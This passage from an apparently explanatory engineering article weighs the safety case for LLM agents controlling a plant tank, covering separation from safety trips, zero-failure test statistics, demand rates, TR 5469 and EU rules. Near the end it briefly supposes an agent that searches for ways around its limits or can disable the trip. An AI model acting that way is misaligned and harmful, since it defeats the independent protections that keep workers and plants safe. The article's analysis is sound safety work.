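A systematic failure has a definite cause, such as a design mistake, and can be eliminated only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or something similar. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, also uses this definition, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces the report unchanged. If an engineer enters the trip level as 36 metres instead of 3.6, the trip fails on every demand, even with a new valve.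 Engineers normally show that they used suitable methods to prevent and find such mistakes, with stricter methods at higher integrity levels, rather than calculate a rate for them.

An LLM's sampled errors share features with both random hardware failures and systematic failures. Suppose a model that controls the inlet valve wrongly picks "open" in one draw out of a hundred. The error comes at an unpredictable moment, like a hardware failure, but no part has worn out and no repair will restore the model. The error rate also varies with the input, because the input determines the model's scores. It could be 1 percent in normal running and 40 percent when the outlet blocks.

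The error also resembles a systematic failure, because training produced the scores and only a change to the model, its input or the sampling can remove the error. But an engineer who enters the same input again may get the right command, which doesn't happen with a trip set to 36 metres. One successful test therefore doesn't rule out a later failure on the same input.

At a temperature of zero, the error becomes an ordinary systematic failure, apart from the rounding effects described earlier. Sampled errors are probably best treated as systematic failures too, triggered by a random draw. But the usual methods against systematic failures are hard to apply. In conventional software, engineers can trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it. According to TR 5469, training data replace the written specification in machine learning, so there are no individual statements to trace.

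### Separate from ordinary control

IEC 61511 requires engineers to keep the safety system separate enough from ordinary control that a fault there cannot compromise it. The PLC, the PID loop and any agent above them are part of ordinary control.

In the earlier example of the stuck sensor, the trip still worked because it had its own sensor. IEC 61511 rules out sharing a device whose failure would both create the demand and disable the protection, unless an analysis shows that the overall risk is still acceptable.

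The calculation of 0.01 assumes that the trip's faults are independent of the event it must respond to. An agent with write access to the trip's logic unit would violate this assumption. So would an agent that can switch the trip into maintenance mode, even if it has never done so, because the same misreading could lead it to both overfill the tank and disable the trip.

### Three thousand clean demands

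Engineers could try to avoid the question of how an LLM's errors arise by testing it many times and counting failures. If the true probability of failure is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The highest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one for which this chance is 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n·ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, which gives

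p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which gives a 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, a record with no failures would have had less than a 5 percent chance of occurring. The figure of one in 670 for the reactor model comes from this rule, because the model had no large errors in 2,000 runs.

To claim fewer than one failure in a thousand demands, engineers need about 3,000 demands without a failure. With one failure in n demands, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the same claim needs about 4,700 demands. For failures per hour, the bound is 3 divided by the hours of operation without a failure. Claiming fewer than one failure per million hours, the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2, requires 3 million hours without a failure, or 342 years on one plant.

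The abstract of the study by Vyas and Mercangöz reports that GPT-4o, with retries, achieved a perfect score on 180 random maps. Even if the trials were independent, 180 successes support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 1.7 percent. An agent that makes 288 decisions a day could stay below that rate and still fail almost five times a day. This bound also applies only to planning routes on random maps of that kind, with a program checking each route.

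The tank's agent would make 3,000 decisions in ten and a half days. If nothing unusual happened in that time, the record would provide very little evidence of how the agent handles a blocked outlet. Trials can support a claim about demands only if they are demands themselves, in roughly the mixture that the plant will produce. They also have to be independent, which is difficult to achieve. A thousand repeats of one prompt at temperature zero amount to one trial, and twenty decisions during the same storm are not twenty separate tests of how the agent handles storms.

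TR 5469 accepts statistical evidence for AI on similar terms. Such evidence can support a confidence interval for the error but not a hard upper bound, and only if the test data resemble the data in use. The document suggests testing rare, severe events more often than they would occur naturally. For the tank, engineers could simulate 3,000 blocked outlets with different levels, flows and sensor faults. This would give them evidence about blocked outlets as the simulator represents them, but not about faults left out of the simulation.

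Each change of model restarts the count of hours, unless engineers can show that the change doesn't affect the result. The trip's makers avoid waiting 342 years by collecting failure data from many identical valves and sensors and testing parts separately. A plant could also pool data from a hundred tanks with the same agent and reach 3 million hours in under three and a half years. But the provider might replace the model several times before then, and all hundred copies can share a fault that hasn't yet appeared at any tank.

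### How an agent uses up the trip's reliability

It is tempting to conclude that a good trip makes the agent's errors harmless. The probability of failure on demand says nothing about how often demands occur, however. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* gives the relation for rare demands, which in rearranged form is

h = d × PFD

Here d is the number of demands a year and h is the number of dangerous events a year, in this case overflows. With a PFD of 0.01, one demand in ten years gives 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 overflows a year, or one in a thousand years. If an agent's errors raise the level to 3.6 metres once a month, the same trip allows 12 × 0.01 = 0.12 overflows a year, or one in about eight years, which is 120 times as many.

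An agent that moves the inlet valve directly could plausibly cause one demand a month on the trip. In the approval example, the checked agent still sent about 530 bad commands a year if the operator accepted everything. If one in 44 of those took the level to 3.6 metres, the trip would have to act about 12 times a year.

The 0.12 is only a rough guide because the formula assumes that demands are rare, and here they come monthly. If demands came once in ten years, staff would usually find a hidden fault in the yearly test before the trip was needed, but with monthly demands the tank usually overflows before the test. If staff then repair the trip, each hidden fault causes only one overflow, so the overflow rate is close to the rate of hidden faults, about 0.02 a year instead of 0.12.

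That holds for worn parts. But if the trip misses one demand in a hundred for a reason nobody finds, such as foam that sometimes makes its sensor misread, 0.12 is the better estimate. Either way, overflows are roughly 20 to 120 times as frequent as before.

At this demand rate, the standards use the right-hand column of the table. To return to one overflow in a thousand years, the plant would need a trip with fewer than one dangerous failure in about 9 million hours, which is at the strict end of SIL 2. The existing trip fails dangerously about once in 440,000 hours. A trip 20 times as reliable could cost more than the agent saves, so the plant would do better to reduce the demands on the existing one.

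IEC 61511 also bars engineers from assuming that an ordinary control system causes demands on the safety system less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, unless they design it to the safety standard. The example of one demand in ten years is close to the best figure a plant may use for its PLC. This limit doesn't justify assuming the same figure for an agent. By the rule of three, showing that an agent is this reliable would take 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without a demand.

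### Where TR 5469 places an agent

TR 5469 sorts uses of AI by their effect on a safety function. The examples below apply its levels to the tank.

| Usage level | Example on the tank |
|---|---|
| A1 | A model inside the trip decides whether to close the valve |
| A2 | A model inside the trip looks for signs of a failing sensor but makes no decision |
| B1 and B2 | A model helps engineers develop the trip but doesn't run in it |
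| C | An agent outside the trip affects how often the level reaches 3.6 metres |
| D | A model summarises the shift log and cannot affect the trip |

Level B has two parts because the function that engineers develop with the AI may or may not make automated decisions.

A second scale classifies the technology. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology with existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, which they can identify. Engineers cannot show that Class III technology has the necessary properties, even with additional methods.

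According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, deep-learning models are more likely to belong to Class II or III. An LLM that makes open-ended decisions would probably be Class III, because its parameters are too complex for engineers to analyse and its possible inputs are almost unlimited. An LLM that can only choose among four pump settings, using a narrow and well-tested range of inputs, might more plausibly qualify as Class II.

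The classification affects setpoint agents, because the document's example of Level C is AI that increases or decreases the demand rate on a safety system. The document offers no adequate set of methods for Class III technology at Level C, just as it offers none for an LLM inside the trip. The plant must therefore justify the agent even if it keeps the agent out of the trip.

The document is not entirely consistent here. A note says Level C includes techniques that clearly provide additional risk reduction and whose failure isn't critical to the acceptable level of risk. An agent that raises demands on the trip from one in ten years to one a month is plainly critical to that risk. Level D would avoid the problem, because existing standards are enough there for any class, but it requires both sufficient segregation and control of the AI's behaviour. A firewall between the agent and the trip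 provides only the segregation, since the agent can still fill the tank.

The protections TR 5469 discusses include conventional backup controllers and the barrier methods described earlier. It warns that if simple limits are too tight, the AI's behaviour merely copies the limiter, and the plant gains nothing from having the AI. It also cautions that human supervisors may not reduce the risk enough and can add risks of their own, as when a driver who hasn't noticed black ice takes over from an autonomous car because it seems to be going too slowly.

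### Standards still in preparation

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it offers guidance but sets no requirements, as the testing company Nemko stresses. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will contain requirements. Part 1 covers AI inside a safety function, AI used to develop one, and conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, according to its DIN project entry, *Artificial intelligence*. Engineers are to use Part 1 together with the existing safety standards.

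The work is unfinished. ISO/IEC's entry for the part with worked examples, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, lists it as a committee draft whose comment period ended on 11 April 2026.

IEC 61508 is also being revised. The 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct software faults at SIL 2 and above, but it has no general method for assessing machine learning. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) lists the third edition as still in development, with a clarification on AI planned, although voting closed on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

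In the draft that the British standards body BSI released for comment, Part 1 applies to Class I software, and to Class II software only in combination with TS 22440. Plants may therefore get the new edition before TS 22440, which it relies on for Class II. Part 1 mentions Class III only to explain that safety integrity levels can apply to the hardware that runs it. The draft scope of Part 3, on software, lists Classes II and III in an unfinished phrase, so it is unclear whether Part 3 covers them. The final wording may differ.

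IEC's *Functional safety* (2026), the current package of IEC 61511 for process plants, contains the 2016 edition and a 2017 amendment. Both are older than the LLM agents that a plant might now want to install. A plant that follows the standard can still assess an agent as part of ordinary control, but it has to work out the agent's demand rate without specific advice.

### The EU AI Act and critical infrastructure

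European law adds duties that do not depend on a safety integrity level. The EU AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if its maker intends it as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. An AI safety component for a waterworks' tank could therefore qualify, but one for the same tank at a chemical plant would not, because the list doesn't include chemical production.

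The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of their data, write technical documentation and have the system record events automatically. They must also design the system so that people can oversee it, recognise automation bias and stop it safely. Operators must assign this oversight to competent people and keep the logs for at least six months. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness but sets no maximum failure rate. For critical infrastructure, providers generally assess their own compliance without an outside body.

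These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them shortly before that date. The legal guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that they now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists by area, including critical infrastructure. For AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws, they apply from 2 August 2028. The stated reason was that harmonised standards and the bodies that assess compliance weren't ready.

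It is unclear whether a setpoint agent counts as a safety component under the Act. The Act's definition includes any component whose failure endangers people or property, which would cover an agent that can flood a work area. But the Act's introductory text describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure but aren't needed for it to function, such as water-pressure monitoring. An agent that runs the tank to save energy doesn't fit that description well.

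Under the 2026 amendment, AI used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or automation is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. *Digital Omnibus on AI* presents this as a change to the rules for products, so it may not apply to infrastructure such as a waterworks. Even if it does, it would not exempt an agent whose failure would endanger health and safety.

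### Machinery from January 2027

The EU Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and covers machines such as pumps, presses and robots. A tank isn't a machine, so the regulation may not cover the high-level trip, but it would cover a pump sold with its own AI controller.

The regulation requires control systems to withstand foreseeable faults and malicious interference without creating a hazard. If a machine operates with some autonomy and its behaviour can evolve, the control system must not take it beyond its defined task and range of movement. It must be possible to correct the machine at all times. Where software performs a safety function, the machine must be able to record data on its safety decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.

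An independent body must assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The phrase clearly covers a controller that keeps learning on site. It is debatable whether it also covers models whose parameters are fixed after training, which include most LLMs.

The AI Act's high-risk duties would originally have applied directly to such machinery as well. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the 2026 amendment moved machinery to a different part of the Act to avoid overlapping rules. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* reports that the Commission can instead add AI requirements under the Machinery Regulation. Until it does, manufacturers may use the AI Act's harmonised standards where these cover the relevant requirements. EUROGIP, a French occupational-safety organisation, notes that the regulation's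 essential safety requirements apply in full even though it has no harmonised standards for AI yet. In January 2027, a manufacturer may therefore have to prove that an AI safety component is safe without an agreed way to do it.

### Allowing AI outside the safety function

Supporters of AI in ordinary control reasonably argue that plants already rely on operators and PLCs that have no safety integrity level, and install separate trips because both can fail. Nobody has to prove that an operator fails less than once in a thousand decisions. If the trip is independent and conventional, engineers can prove its reliability without understanding the LLM. TR 5469 and the planned TS 22440 both include this arrangement in their scope.

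An agent might even reduce risk. If it detects a blocked outlet early and halves the demands on the trip from one in ten years to one in twenty, it also halves the overflows. This is hard to prove from experience, because supporting a claim of one demand in twenty years takes 60 years of operation without a demand.

The objection about demand rates is the strongest in daily operation, because designers sized a plant's existing trip for the demands they expected. Trips also cover only identified hazards. The tank has no trip to protect a crew at an open hatch at 2.5 metres, because the designers expected operators to keep the level down during maintenance. An agent that replaces those operators removes a protection that the safety calculation may not include.

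Even a successful trip can cause problems in other parts of the plant. If the tank supplies a reactor's cooling water, an agent that triggers the tank's trip every month could also increase the demands on the reactor's own safety system.

Independence is also harder to maintain against an agent that searches for ways around its limits than against a worn valve. Engineers normally look for shared causes of failure, such as a common power supply or sensor, or the same maintenance error. After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, they would also have to consider shared passwords, package servers and engineering workstations. A safety trip with no network connection removes most of these routes, though staff have to go to it in person to change a setting or read its diagnostics.

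A plant that accepts the argument for AI outside the safety function can at least check the demand rate on which the argument depends. If the safety calculation assumes one demand in ten years, the chance of two or more in a single year is about one in 200. After a second demand within a year, the plant has good reason to withdraw the agent's write access until engineers have found the cause.
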